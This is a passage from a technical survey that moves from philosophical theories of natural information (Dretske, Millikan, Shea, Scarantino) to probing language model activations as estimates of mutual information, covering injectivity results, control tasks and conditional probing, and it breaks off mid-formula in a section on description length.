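Shea refers to a region of space and time because correlations vary with the population of cases. Some marine bacteria contain magnetic particles that point them north. In the northern hemisphere, this takes them down toward the low-oxygen water they need. In the southern hemisphere, north leads up, so including bacteria from there weakens or removes the correlation between the direction of the magnets and the lack of oxygen. Ruth Millikan, who had earlier defended a correlational theory, objected that Shea gives no way to choose the region. One could draw a star-shaped patch of ocean around a single bacterium and calculate the correlation there. She holds that the relevant cases are those the animal or its species has sampled. Scarantino accepts this for many purposes, but treats it as a special case of relying on background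 data, which need not consist of frequencies.

Even once the population is settled, far too many correlations remain. Lean gives the example of tree rings, which appear to be information only for the people who study them, whereas a biologist needs a sense in which something is information for the organism. In later work, Shea responds by picking out the correlations that a system exploits, meaning those that explain how it succeeds at its tasks. For example, certain cells in a frog's eye fire when a small black thing passes, and their firing also correlates with the presence of nutritious flying objects. The correlation with small black things helps to explain the frog's feeding only because such things tend to be food, while the correlation with food explains it directly, so on Shea's theory the cells represent food. This restriction applies to representation, however, and correlational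 information itself remains plentiful.

### The case for truth and law

Millikan came to think that a change in probability is not enough for natural information, even when there is a good reason for the change. In her 2013 account, a sign must belong to a non-accidental pattern, and the thing it signifies must occur. A child's fever caused by flu is not a sign of measles, however strongly fever correlates with measles in the area. She also objects that some signs belong to no repeated sequence. A child's mitten on the path shows that she is home from school, though no one has a record of earlier mittens. Scarantino has a straightforward reply, because on his view of probability the mitten can make it rational to be more confident that the child is home even when there is no frequency to consult.

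The argument about truth is harder to settle. Scarantino imagines that measles, flu and dengue each have a prior probability of 0.1, and that fever raises the probability of measles to 0.99, raises that of flu only to 0.1001 and lowers that of dengue to 0.0001. If the patient has flu, then on Millikan's account the fever is a sign of flu, though nobody could learn of the flu from it. It is not a sign of measles, though any doctor would infer measles from it. As Scarantino interprets the account, fever could even be a sign of dengue. He grants that requiring a positive correlation would fix the dengue case, but it would not fix the flu case. A similar problem arises in laboratory conditioning. If a bell nearly always precedes an electric shock and once in a thousand trials precedes sugar, a trained rat freezes on hearing it, even on the trial with the sugar, because the bell is correlated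 with shocks.

Some philosophers still defend both of Dretske's requirements and say that his critics have confused separate problems. They think the definition is too strict because of what it demands of the link between signal and state, not because it requires truth. This seems right as far as it goes, since a requirement of truth alone would disqualify only the detector's false alarms. They also deny that a theory of natural information has to solve the problem of choosing a population, because natural information could not determine the content of a cognitive state by itself anyway. But anyone who requires truth and allows imperfect links faces the same problem as Millikan. Two firings that an observer cannot tell apart will carry different information if the property is present for only one of them. Another option is to say that only a long sequence of signs, and not a single sign,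 carries probabilistic information. A series of smoke sightings, nine tenths of them with fire, would then carry the information that fire usually accompanies smoke. This keeps the truth requirement but doesn't explain what an individual signal carries, which was what Dretske set out to do.

### What animals use and what scientists mean

Stegmann distinguishes the claim that probabilistic relations matter to animals from the claim that the word "information" in science refers to such relations. Both may be true, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

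There is good evidence that changes in probability matter to animals. Robert Rescorla exposed rats to tones and electric shocks. When shocks followed 40 percent of tones and never occurred without one, the rats learned the association as strongly as they could. They learned it almost as well when shocks followed 20 percent of tones and never occurred otherwise. They hardly learned it when the probability of a shock was 20 percent both with and without the tone. The tone and the shock coincided equally often in the two 20 percent conditions, so the rats learned less in the second because the tone no longer changed the probability of a shock. A rise in probability can thus help to explain why an animal acquires a habit, and the habit explains what the animal does on a given day.

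It is not sufficient, however. A rat that has already learned to expect a shock from a noise does not learn to expect it from a light that comes with the noise, although the light also raises the probability of the shock. Quails made ill after drinking blue water learn to avoid blue water, but they don't learn to avoid water with a distinctive flavor. What an animal can learn from a signal depends on what it already expects and what sort of animal it is.

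Stegmann finds the probabilistic theories much weaker as an account of what scientists mean by "information". One of his examples is learning from a single trial. Rats will avoid a food after one episode of illness, even if x-rays rather than the food caused it. Researchers describe some learning of this kind in terms of information, yet the food does not raise the physical probability of illness. This example is less damaging to Scarantino's theory than to the others, since one bad experience might make it rational to expect another.

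Vervet monkey alarm calls are a more serious problem. Ethologists say that the monkeys' eagle alarm carries the information that an eagle or other aerial predator is approaching. The call also raises the probability that something with feathers or two eyes is approaching, and that other monkeys are about to run into the bushes, but no ethologist lists these as its content. Stegmann thinks ethologists single out the eagle because they assume that the call makes monkeys that hear it mentally represent an aerial predator. If so, "information" already refers to something about the receiver. Scarantino concedes that scientists sometimes use the word for representation, but maintains that representation depends on natural information in his sense.

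The accounts differ on six choices.

| Account | Single signal or average | Background data | Reference distribution | Law or non-accidental link | Truth of the indicated state | Role of a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske (1981) | Single signal | The receiver's knowledge | Not specified; stable conditions assumed | Law | Required | Supplies background knowledge |
| Scarantino and Piccinini | Single signal | Not in the definition | Circumstances in which the correlation is reliable | Reliable correlation, though not in the formal condition | Not required for information "about" | None |
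| Scarantino | Single signal; averages to mutual information | Essential; may be hypothetical | Set by the background data | Not required | Not required | Actual or hypothetical recipient |
| Skyrms (2010) | Single signal; also averaged over states | Not explicit | Prior probabilities of the states | Not required | Not required | None for information |
| Isaac | Single event | None | One stable distribution over all events | Stable probabilities, whatever their cause | Not required | None |
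| Shea (2007) | Type of signal | None | A region of space and time | A common natural reason | Not required | None for information; later work adds exploitation for representation |
| Millikan (2013) | Single signal | The cases sampled | Cases the animal or species has sampled | Non-accidental pattern | Required | Essential |

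## Probing as an estimate of mutual information

Shannon's mutual information is an average over many signals and states, and in 2020 Pimentel and colleagues proposed that probes should estimate this average. Researchers had often described probing as measuring how much information activations hold about some linguistic property, and the proposal gave that description an exact meaning. Surprisingly, it also implies that researchers should always prefer the probe that predicts best, however complex it is, and that a sentence's activations hold exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. The second implication makes it unclear why anyone should probe activations.

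### A lower bound from the probe's errors

The unknown part of the mutual information H(T) − H(T | R) is the second term, which depends on the true probabilities p(t | r). The probe's own probabilities q(t | r) give a way to bound it. For any tag and activation,

−log₂ q(t | r) = −log₂ p(t | r) + log₂ [p(t | r) / q(t | r)]

Now average both sides over the pairs of tags and activations that actually occur. The left side becomes the probe's cross-entropy, and the first term on the right becomes the conditional entropy H(T | R). The last term becomes the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a single activation r, the divergence is

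KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t | r) log₂ [p(t | r) / q(t | r)]

where the sum runs over the tags, and the expected divergence is the average of this over activations. Therefore

H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + expected KL

The divergence is never negative. To see why, note that ln x is never greater than x − 1. With x = q/p, this means that the average of ln(q/p) is at most Σ q − Σ p, which is at most zero, and the divergence is the negative of that average, up to a change of units. It equals zero only when the probe's probabilities match the true ones. Substituting into the definition of mutual information gives

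I(T; R) = H(T) − H_q(T | R) + expected KL ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

A researcher can estimate both terms on the far right, so every probe yields a lower bound on the mutual information. The overcautious observer of the detector described earlier got 0.36 bits when the true figure was 0.53. The 0.17-bit difference is the divergence between the observer's probability of 0.7 and the true probability of 0.9.

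For a given property and set of activations, H(T) and H(T | R) are fixed, so a probe with a lower cross-entropy must have a smaller divergence and give a tighter bound. The formula does not include the probe's size, so a deep network that predicts better than a linear probe also gives a better estimate. For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues therefore trained 50 multilayer networks with randomly chosen sizes and other settings, and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data. For English text tagged with 16 parts of speech, the tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The best probe on activations from multilingual BERT, a language model trained on many languages, had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits on test data, so the activations held at least 3.38 bits about the tag.

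This argument rejects a question that Hewitt and Liang had asked in 2019, namely whether an accurate probe shows that activations encode linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues called this a false dichotomy, because a probe that has learned to predict tags from activations has thereby shown that the information is in them. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the original question. They rearranged the same equation:

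H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + expected KL

They argued that a low cross-entropy can come from high mutual information or from a low divergence, and that in the second case the probe has learned the task. But a low divergence can't bring the cross-entropy below H(T | R). If the activations held no information about the tag, even a perfect probe would have a cross-entropy of 3.61 bits. So a low cross-entropy does establish high mutual information for a single set of activations. The objection is stronger for comparisons between two sets, such as two layers or two models, because a difference in cross-entropy may come entirely from the divergences.

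### What a good score proves, and a bad one

The bound concerns averages over a population, so the researcher has to measure the cross-entropy on pairs the probe has not trained on. A large enough probe can memorize random labels for its training pairs and reach a cross-entropy near zero on them, but it would do no better than guessing on new pairs. If the probe's cross-entropy on a large held-out sample is clearly below H(T), the activation and the property are statistically dependent in the population the sample came from.

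The population from which a probe's data are drawn may be narrow. Suppose a researcher tests for truth with true statements from an encyclopedia and false ones written by volunteers. A probe that picks up on the encyclopedia's style will score well on held-out statements from the same collection. The dependence between activation and truth is real in that population, but it could vanish in another.

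A bad score proves much less than a good one. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, each 1 or −1 with equal probability and independent of the other, and a property is present exactly when the two numbers are equal. The activation determines the property, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear probe can only add up weighted evidence from each number, and neither number alone is evidence either way. The probe therefore does best by assigning probability 0.5 every time, which gives a cross-entropy of 1 bit and an estimate of zero. A probe with one hidden layer could recover the whole bit. A bad score can therefore mean either that the divergence is large or that the information is absent.

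Accuracy is a poor substitute for cross-entropy in estimating mutual information. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, calculated how much the estimate can vary at a given accuracy. Consider a probe that is right 90 percent of the time about a property present in half of all cases, and that never gives the correct answer a probability below 0.01. By their formula, its estimate could be anywhere from about −0.56 to 0.9 bits, depending on the probabilities it assigns to its answers when right and when wrong. They add that such extreme cases are unlikely in practice, which may be why accuracy has often worked well enough.

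Sample size also limits estimates of mutual information. McAllester (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that a lower bound guaranteed with high confidence for every possible distribution can't grow faster than the logarithm of the number of samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the result in terms of the number of samples needed, which grows exponentially with the mutual information. The limit hardly matters for part-of-speech tags, because 17 tags can carry at most 4.1 bits and a few dozen examples would satisfy it.

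Guaranteeing a bound on mutual information takes far more data for richer properties. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) estimate that an average English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its own syntax tree, the diagram of which word depends on which. A guaranteed bound of that size would require on the order of 2^31.2 sentences, or about 2.5 billion, far more than anyone has annotated. This figure therefore has to be an estimate that relies on the models behind it. When every tree in a sample is different, the data alone isn't enough to determine how many other trees were possible.

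### Processing cannot add information

The other surprising consequence comes from a standard theorem, the data processing inequality. Suppose that Z is computed from R alone, perhaps with some added randomness, so that once R is known Z reveals nothing more about T. Then

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; Z)

The proof takes two lines. The information that R and Z together carry about T can be split in two ways:

I(T; R, Z) = I(T; R) + I(T; Z | R) = I(T; Z) + I(T; R | Z)

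The term I(T; Z | R) is the information Z adds about T for someone who already has R, and it is zero by assumption. So I(T; R) equals I(T; Z) plus I(T; R | Z). Since I(T; R | Z) cannot be negative, I(T; R) is at least as large as I(T; Z). The two are equal only when R adds no information about T for someone who already has Z.

A network computes its activations from a sentence S, so the activations can't carry more information about the tag than the sentence does. Now suppose that no two sentences produce the same activations. Mathematicians call such a mapping injective. The activations then determine the sentence, and in principle one could compute the sentence back from them. The inequality therefore applies in the other direction too, and the activations cannot carry less information than the sentence. It follows that

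I(T; R) = I(T; S)

Pimentel and colleagues proved this for BERT, assuming that every activation is unique. They admitted that the result makes searching for syntax in activations look nonsensical, since the researcher knows the answer before training any probe.

The result holds regardless of how well a network has learned language. Encrypting a text with a fixed key is also an injective mapping, so the encrypted text carries as many bits about the parts of speech as the original does. The same is true of a language model with random weights, provided that it maps different sentences to different activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, almost surely do this before training if their weights and activations are real numbers. Mutual information therefore can't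 distinguish a trained model from such an untrained one.

The mutual information between a layer and a label should never rise from one layer to the next, since each layer is computed from the one before. Yet probe scores often do rise. Choi and colleagues probed the 24 layers of XLS-R, a speech model, to identify which of 76 words a short recording contained. The estimates from linear probes peaked in the middle layers. When they used all the later layers as part of the probe and trained those too, the estimates were higher throughout. They concluded that the early layers already contained the information, but in a form that a linear probe couldn't use.

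This is probably right, but the inequality applies to a whole layer, and Choi and colleagues averaged each layer's activations over the length of the recording. A layer's average is not computed from the average at the layer below, so the information in the averages could really have risen. A single token's activations in a language model can also gain information at later layers, because they draw on the activations of other tokens. The rise from 88 to 92 percent accuracy between the input embeddings and layer 30 of LLaMA-3-8B therefore doesn't conflict with the inequality.

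### Dretske's chains

Dretske's xerox principle, that information must survive copying, also concerns chains of signals. On his definition of information, it is a theorem of probability, because if C makes B certain and B makes A certain, then C makes A certain. The data processing inequality covers imperfect links too, and says that information can be lost along the chain but cannot increase.

Suppose that a second device reads the output of the 0.9 detector and reports it correctly 90 percent of the time, and a third device reads the second in the same way. The second device is right about the property with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the third with probability 0.756. If the property is present half the time, the mutual information falls from 0.53 bits at the detector to 0.32 at the second device and 0.20 at the third. Suppes called such a loss a "decay of information".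 Graded accounts have no threshold, but on an account with a threshold of 0.9, the detector would carry the information that the property is present and the second device would not, even though each link meets the threshold on its own.

The graded account, however, must also assume that the earlier signal matters only by way of the later one. Otherwise, raising a probability may not carry over from link to link. For example, being a penguin makes an animal certain to be a bird, and being a bird makes it more likely to fly, but penguins don't fly. The data processing inequality requires the same assumption, and a layered network satisfies it because the input affects each layer only through the layer before.

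If every text produces different activations, a language model is a perfect copier in Dretske's sense. The activations make it certain which text the model received, and the connection is lawful, since a different text would have produced different activations. Few real signals meet Dretske's standard, but these would. By the xerox principle, they would also carry any further information that the text carries. They would carry nothing more. For example, the activations for "They saw her duck" don't settle whether "duck" is a noun or a verb, because the sentence doesn't settle it.

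### Are activations unique?

In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues argued only informally that each sentence gets a unique activation. There are countably many sentences, while the possible activations form a continuum. If a model picked activations at random from that continuum, the chance of ever picking the same one twice would be zero. This shows that every sentence could have its own activation, but not that a trained network gives it one, and many of a transformer's components map different inputs to the same output.

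Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, gave a proof for decoder-only transformers, which read text from left to right and predict the next token. The proof uses the squared distance between the last-token activations of two different prompts, as a function of the model's weights. This function combines smooth operations such as multiplication, exponentials and division, so it is real-analytic. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve has no area.

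They then showed that the distance is not zero everywhere by describing weights that keep the two prompts apart. If the prompts differ in the last token, the network can pass that token's embedding straight through. If they differ earlier, an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, can copy the first differing token into the last position. So the weights that make this pair of prompts collide form a set of measure zero. A model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length has only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that make at least one pair collide also form a set of measure zero, and random initial weights fall into it with probability zero. Finally, they proved that a step of gradient descent can't shrink a region of possible weights to a set with zero volume, so training almost surely never leads to a collision either.

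*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to the model's output. If the extension holds, even the model's next-token probabilities would identify the entire prompt.

The theorem is about ideal networks with real-valued weights, but computers store rounded numbers. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, notes that the guarantee does not cover low-precision training or clipping weights or gradients to a maximum size. Rounding also means that some prompts must share the same last-token activation. In a model of the LLaMA-3 family with 4,096 numbers per activation, stored at 16 bits each, an activation takes up 65,536 bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes just under 17 bits, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible activations.

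Nobody seems to have found two prompts with identical activations in a model running at its normal precision. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and computer code, about 5 billion pairs for each model, and found no collisions, which they defined as pairs less than 0.000001 apart. The closest pair in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart. They also added every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest activations, which gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no collisions. Rounding the weights to 4 bits did not produce any either.

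Rounding the activations themselves is more damaging. Von Strauss found no collisions when he rounded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 8 bits per number, but at 4 bits he found 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. Even these collisions may remove little mutual information. A collision loses information about a property only if the property is more likely for one prompt than for the other, and the loss is weighted by how often those prompts occur. Most possible prompts of 3,900 tokens are random strings that nobody will ever type. For ordinary text at ordinary precision, the activations of a whole prompt carry very nearly all of the prompt's information.

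Noise would matter more than rounding. If activations varied randomly from one run to the next, as the responses of neurons in a brain do, two prompts could be reliably told apart only if their activations differed by more than the typical size of the noise. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a prompt can still be recovered exactly if the errors are smaller than half the distance between the closest candidates. Von Strauss found that the activations least sensitive to changes in the prompt became even less sensitive as prompts grew longer, so long prompts are easier to confuse.

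Which activation a researcher probes also matters. In a model that processes text from left to right, a token's activation depends only on the text up to that token. In "love is blind", the activation for "love" can't reflect the later words, which show that "love" is a noun. The theorem guarantees only that such an activation identifies the text so far. BERT processes text in both directions, so each activation can draw on the whole sentence, but the 2025 proof doesn't cover models like BERT. Before the first layer, two occurrences of "love" may have the same vector, in which case the vector doesn't identify the text.

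Recovering a text from its activations is possible in practice as well as in principle. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm that works from left to right, trying candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed activation. It exactly recovered all 100 of their test prompts from GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. Each prompt had 20 tokens and took 28 seconds on average. The algorithm needs the activations at every position, and finding an efficient method that uses only the last one remains an open problem. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the general problem as having a single correct answer, and says that "the difficulty lies in computing it efficiently".

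Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the information is still present in the activations. This holds for properties that the text determines. A probe for whether a statement is true might still fail because nothing in the wording distinguishes true statements from false ones, and then the activations hold no information about truth either.

### Eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted to measure something. They compared the activations with a baseline that they called a control function, which is any function c applied to the activation. By the data processing inequality, c(R) can't carry more information than R. The difference between the two is the gain:

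gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

Their control functions kept only the identity of the word, so "love" had the same vector in every sentence. The gain is then the information that context adds about the tag. If all activations are unique, it equals I(T; S | W), the information that the whole sentence S provides about the tag T for someone who already knows the word W. This quantity does not depend on BERT, so, as they recognized, a perfect probe would measure a fact about the language and nothing about the activations.

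Actual probes are imperfect, so the researchers estimated the gain. They trained one probe on multilingual BERT and another on vectors from fastText, an older method that assigns each word a fixed vector, and took the difference between the probes' cross-entropies. They did this for parts of speech and for dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, such as subject or object. Amounts in the table are in bits, and percentages are shares of the entropy of the tags or labels.

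| Language | Training words | Tag entropy | Tag cross-entropy, BERT | Tag cross-entropy, fastText | Gain for part of speech | Gain for dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.13 (3.1%) |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 (0.5%) | 0.17 (4.1%) |
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 (4.4%) | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.10 (2.2%) |
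| Indonesian | 97,495 | 3.24 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 (−0.8%) | 0.36 (8.6%) |
| Korean | 295,899 | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 (8.8%) | 0.36 (8.7%) |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 3.17 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 (4.4%) | 0.26 (6.5%) |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 (−3.5%) | 0.06 (1.6%) |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 2.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 (−0.1%) | 0.23 (6.2%) |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 0.05 (1.2%) |
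| Urdu | 108,674 | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 (2.8%) | 0.30 (8.0%) |

BERT improved on fastText for parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages, by less than 9 percent. It improved on fastText for dependency labels in all eleven, with the largest gain, about 12 percent, in English. Pimentel and colleagues concluded from this that BERT's activations hold little more information about syntax than a simple baseline, and that parts of speech are a poor test of what context contributes.

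The percentages understate the gains. The English dependency labels had an entropy of 4.48 bits. The fastText probe left 1.00 bit of uncertainty and the BERT probe left 0.45, so BERT removed more than half of the uncertainty that remained with fastText. There was also little to gain on parts of speech, because the gain can't exceed the uncertainty that remains once the word is known. In the Turkish data, that uncertainty was 0.08 bits by a simple count, although such counts tend to underestimate it.

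The true gain can't be negative, and yet six of the estimates are. Each cross-entropy exceeds the corresponding conditional entropy by an expected divergence, so

estimated gain = true gain + KL for the fastText probe − KL for the BERT probe

The estimate falls below zero when the BERT probe's error exceeds the fastText probe's error by more than the true gain. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from a finite training set. A probe on BERT could in theory identify the word and then make the same prediction as the fastText probe, but it has to learn to do this from vectors that change with every context. The amount of training data can't be the whole explanation, since the estimate is negative for Finnish, with over 160,000 training words, and positive for Marathi, with fewer than 3,000.

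A second baseline in the same experiment shows how large these errors can be. It gave each word its own arbitrary vector, which the probe adjusted during training. Both this vector and the fastText vector identify the word, so in principle they carry the same information about its tag. For Finnish, however, the probe's cross-entropy was 0.19 bits with fastText vectors and 0.80 bits with arbitrary ones. FastText gives similar vectors to similar words, which helps a probe with words it has not seen in training, whereas an arbitrary vector for a new word does not help. BERT's estimated gain for Finnish is −2 percent over fastText and 17 percent over the arbitrary vectors, even though the true gain should be the same. Most of the differences in this experiment therefore reflect how hard the information was to extract rather than how much there was.

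Pimentel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They suggested that BERT may make the syntactic information in a sentence easier to extract, and urged researchers to study "ease of extraction" instead of the amount of information. They did not define ease of extraction. The number of layers in the probe is not a suitable measure, because a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is large enough. They thought the amount of training data a probe needs was more promising, because better activations should make their probes easier to learn. They also accepted that simple probes have an advantage after all, because if a simple probe succeeds, the information has a structure that later parts of the network could easily exploit. By 2022, Pimentel and colleagues treated it as settled that mutual information is the same for all activations that reflect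 the whole sentence, and that probing makes sense only with some constraint on the probe.

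## Control tasks and description length

Mutual information does not measure how hard information is to extract. Two methods account for this difficulty by separating what the activations supply from what the probe learns by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) used control tasks, which test how well the same probe learns labels that have nothing to do with language. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured both how hard the labels are to learn and the errors that remain afterwards.

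### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang built a control task for part-of-speech tagging by assigning each distinct word a random tag, drawn from the 45 real tags at their usual frequencies. Each word kept its tag in every sentence, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition throughout the corpus, and "the" as a past-tense verb.

Nothing in English connects "dog" with prepositions, so a language model can't have learned the connection from its training text. To get the label right, a probe has to identify the word from its activation and use the label that word had in the probe's own training data. If the word wasn't in that data, the probe can only guess. The best possible accuracy is therefore the share of test words that also occur in the probe's training data, plus whatever guessing achieves on the rest.

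Selectivity compares the two tasks:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

Hewitt and Liang also probed for each word's head, the word it depends on in the sentence's syntax tree. For the control task, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The results below are percentages for the first layer of ELMo above its word embeddings.

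| Probe | Tags, real | Tags, control | Selectivity | Heads, real | Heads, control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (bilinear for heads) | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The linear probe and the probe with one hidden layer differ by 0.1 points in accuracy on real tags but by more than 20 points on random tags. A probe with 1,000 hidden units can memorize a label for nearly every word, so its 97.3 percent accuracy on real tags is weak evidence that the activations are organized by part of speech. The real task doesn't require that much capacity. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer to 10 units, accuracy on real tags was still 97.2 percent and selectivity rose to 16.6. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity, since the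 real tags take fewer examples to learn than the random ones. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way of constraining probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on the first, at 96.6 percent, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Control accuracy dropped from 71.2 to 65.2 percent, so words are harder to identify from the second layer. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer's small lead in accuracy might come from easier access to word identity rather than from a better encoding of part of speech. Their results are compatible with this but don't establish it, because a probe that could use word identity may not have done so.

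### Disputes over the control

Pimentel and colleagues pointed out that a lookup table with no learned weights solves the control task as well as anything can. The table stores the label that each word had in the training data and returns the most common label for new words. They also objected that a control task gives each word a single label, which removes the ambiguity of real tagging. Finally, maximizing selectivity leads researchers to choose probes that are bad at memorizing, but memorizing is part of knowing a language, most obviously in learning words.

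The lookup table is a weak objection. Hewitt and Liang wanted a task that could be solved only by memorizing, and a probe, unlike the table, must first recover the word from an activation. The point about memorizing confuses what the network has learned with what the probe has learned. If a network has learned that "dog" and "table" are nouns, their activations should share some feature that a probe can learn from a few examples and apply to nouns it has never seen labeled. A probe that learns each word's tag separately gets the tags from the annotators rather than from the network.

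The objection about ambiguity is harder to answer. A control task can be easier than the real one, as it was when probes with one hidden layer predicted heads. Selectivity is then negative even though the activations help, so zero is not a natural floor. Selectivity is also a doubtful rule for choosing a probe. The more accurate probes for heads were less selective, and Hewitt and Liang accepted that a researcher might sometimes prefer them.

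The two groups interpreted the same mistakes differently. The probe with a hidden layer often tagged words like "Systems" in company names as plural proper nouns. Hewitt and Liang suspected that it was combining separate signs that a word was plural and that it was a name. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the more complex probe was more accurate overall, so the simpler one would mislead researchers more often.

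Once the control task's random table is fixed, a word determines its control label, so an activation that identifies the word also determines the label. Such activations carry all the information there is about the control labels, and the control probe's entire cross-entropy is divergence, the part due to imperfect learning. Selectivity therefore compares labels that a probe can learn by a general rule with labels that it must learn word by word, rather than information that is present with information that is absent. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), Zhu and Rudzicz found that cross-entropy versions of selectivity and of Pimentel's gain over a control function have closely related estimation errors, and that the two are equivalent if the randomization is ideal.

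In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) later challenged the claim that only the probe can learn a control task. Instead of using a separate classifier, they trained a short series of vectors, placed them before the input to GPT-2, and had the model predict the tag as its next token. They compared this method with ordinary probes on the trained model and on a copy with all its weights randomly reset.

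| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained, control | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Two-layer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the trained model, at 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe. On the random model it looks like the best method, because its accuracy is barely above the 12.6 percent from always giving the most common tag, so it seems to learn little by itself. All three methods also did worse on the control task when the model was random. Li and colleagues concluded that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe.

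This refutes the strong claim, but Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers had already relied on a weaker one. Control accuracy measures how easily a particular type of probe can learn a word list from a given set of activations. Prompting is also an unusual probe, since the added vectors change the computation in every layer, and a trained network may be much better than a random one at linking words to labels when prompted.

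### What activations add to a baseline

A network with random weights is a common baseline, since it has learned nothing about language. The result depends heavily on which weights the researcher resets. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and passed them through an untrained network, and a linear probe on its output still tagged 96.3 percent of words correctly. This accuracy was only 0.3 points below that of a linear probe on ELMo's second layer, although selectivity was about 11 points lower. Li and colleagues reset the embeddings too, and their linear probe reached only 38.8 percent. The models and data differ, but much of this gap probably comes from the trained embeddings, which help a probe in the same way as fastText's vectors.

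Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's score can also hide what the activations contribute. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, imagine an activation that encodes a word's tag only when the word's identity doesn't determine it. Few words are ambiguous, so a probe on this activation would score lower than a probe on word embeddings. The subtraction would then give a negative result, even though the activation supplies the information that the embeddings lack.

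Their solution is to give the baseline to both probes. Let B be the baseline vector, such as a word embedding, and R the activation. Then

conditional score = Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])

where [B; R] joins the two vectors end to end, 0 is a vector of zeros that fills the empty space, and Perf is the negative of the probe's cross-entropy. A probe that receives both vectors can always ignore R, so a negative score can come only from imperfect training. The following results are for linear probes on ELMo, in bits, with the word embeddings as the baseline.

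| Property | Layer 1, subtracted | Layer 2, subtracted | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Conditioning halves the first layer's lead over the second on part of speech, from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. Hewitt and Liang were therefore partly right that access to word identity favored the first layer, but it stays slightly ahead without that advantage. The effect of conditioning was clearer in RoBERTa, which has twelve layers above its embeddings. Under subtraction, information about part of speech appeared to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that what fades is the information already in the embeddings, and that the rest persists much deeper. Conditioning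 did not change the pattern across RoBERTa's layers for named entities or sentiment.

### Sending the labels

Description length measures how many bits a sender must transmit for a receiver to recover every tag, when both have the activations but only the sender has the tags. If both already have the same trained probe, the sender can encode each tag in −log₂ q(t | r) bits, so the total is the probe's cross-entropy times the number of words. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the sender must convey that too, and a probe that has memorized a long list of words will take many bits to convey.

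The sender could transmit the probe's weights θ first and then the tags:

L = L(θ) − Σ log₂ p_θ(tᵢ | rᵢ)

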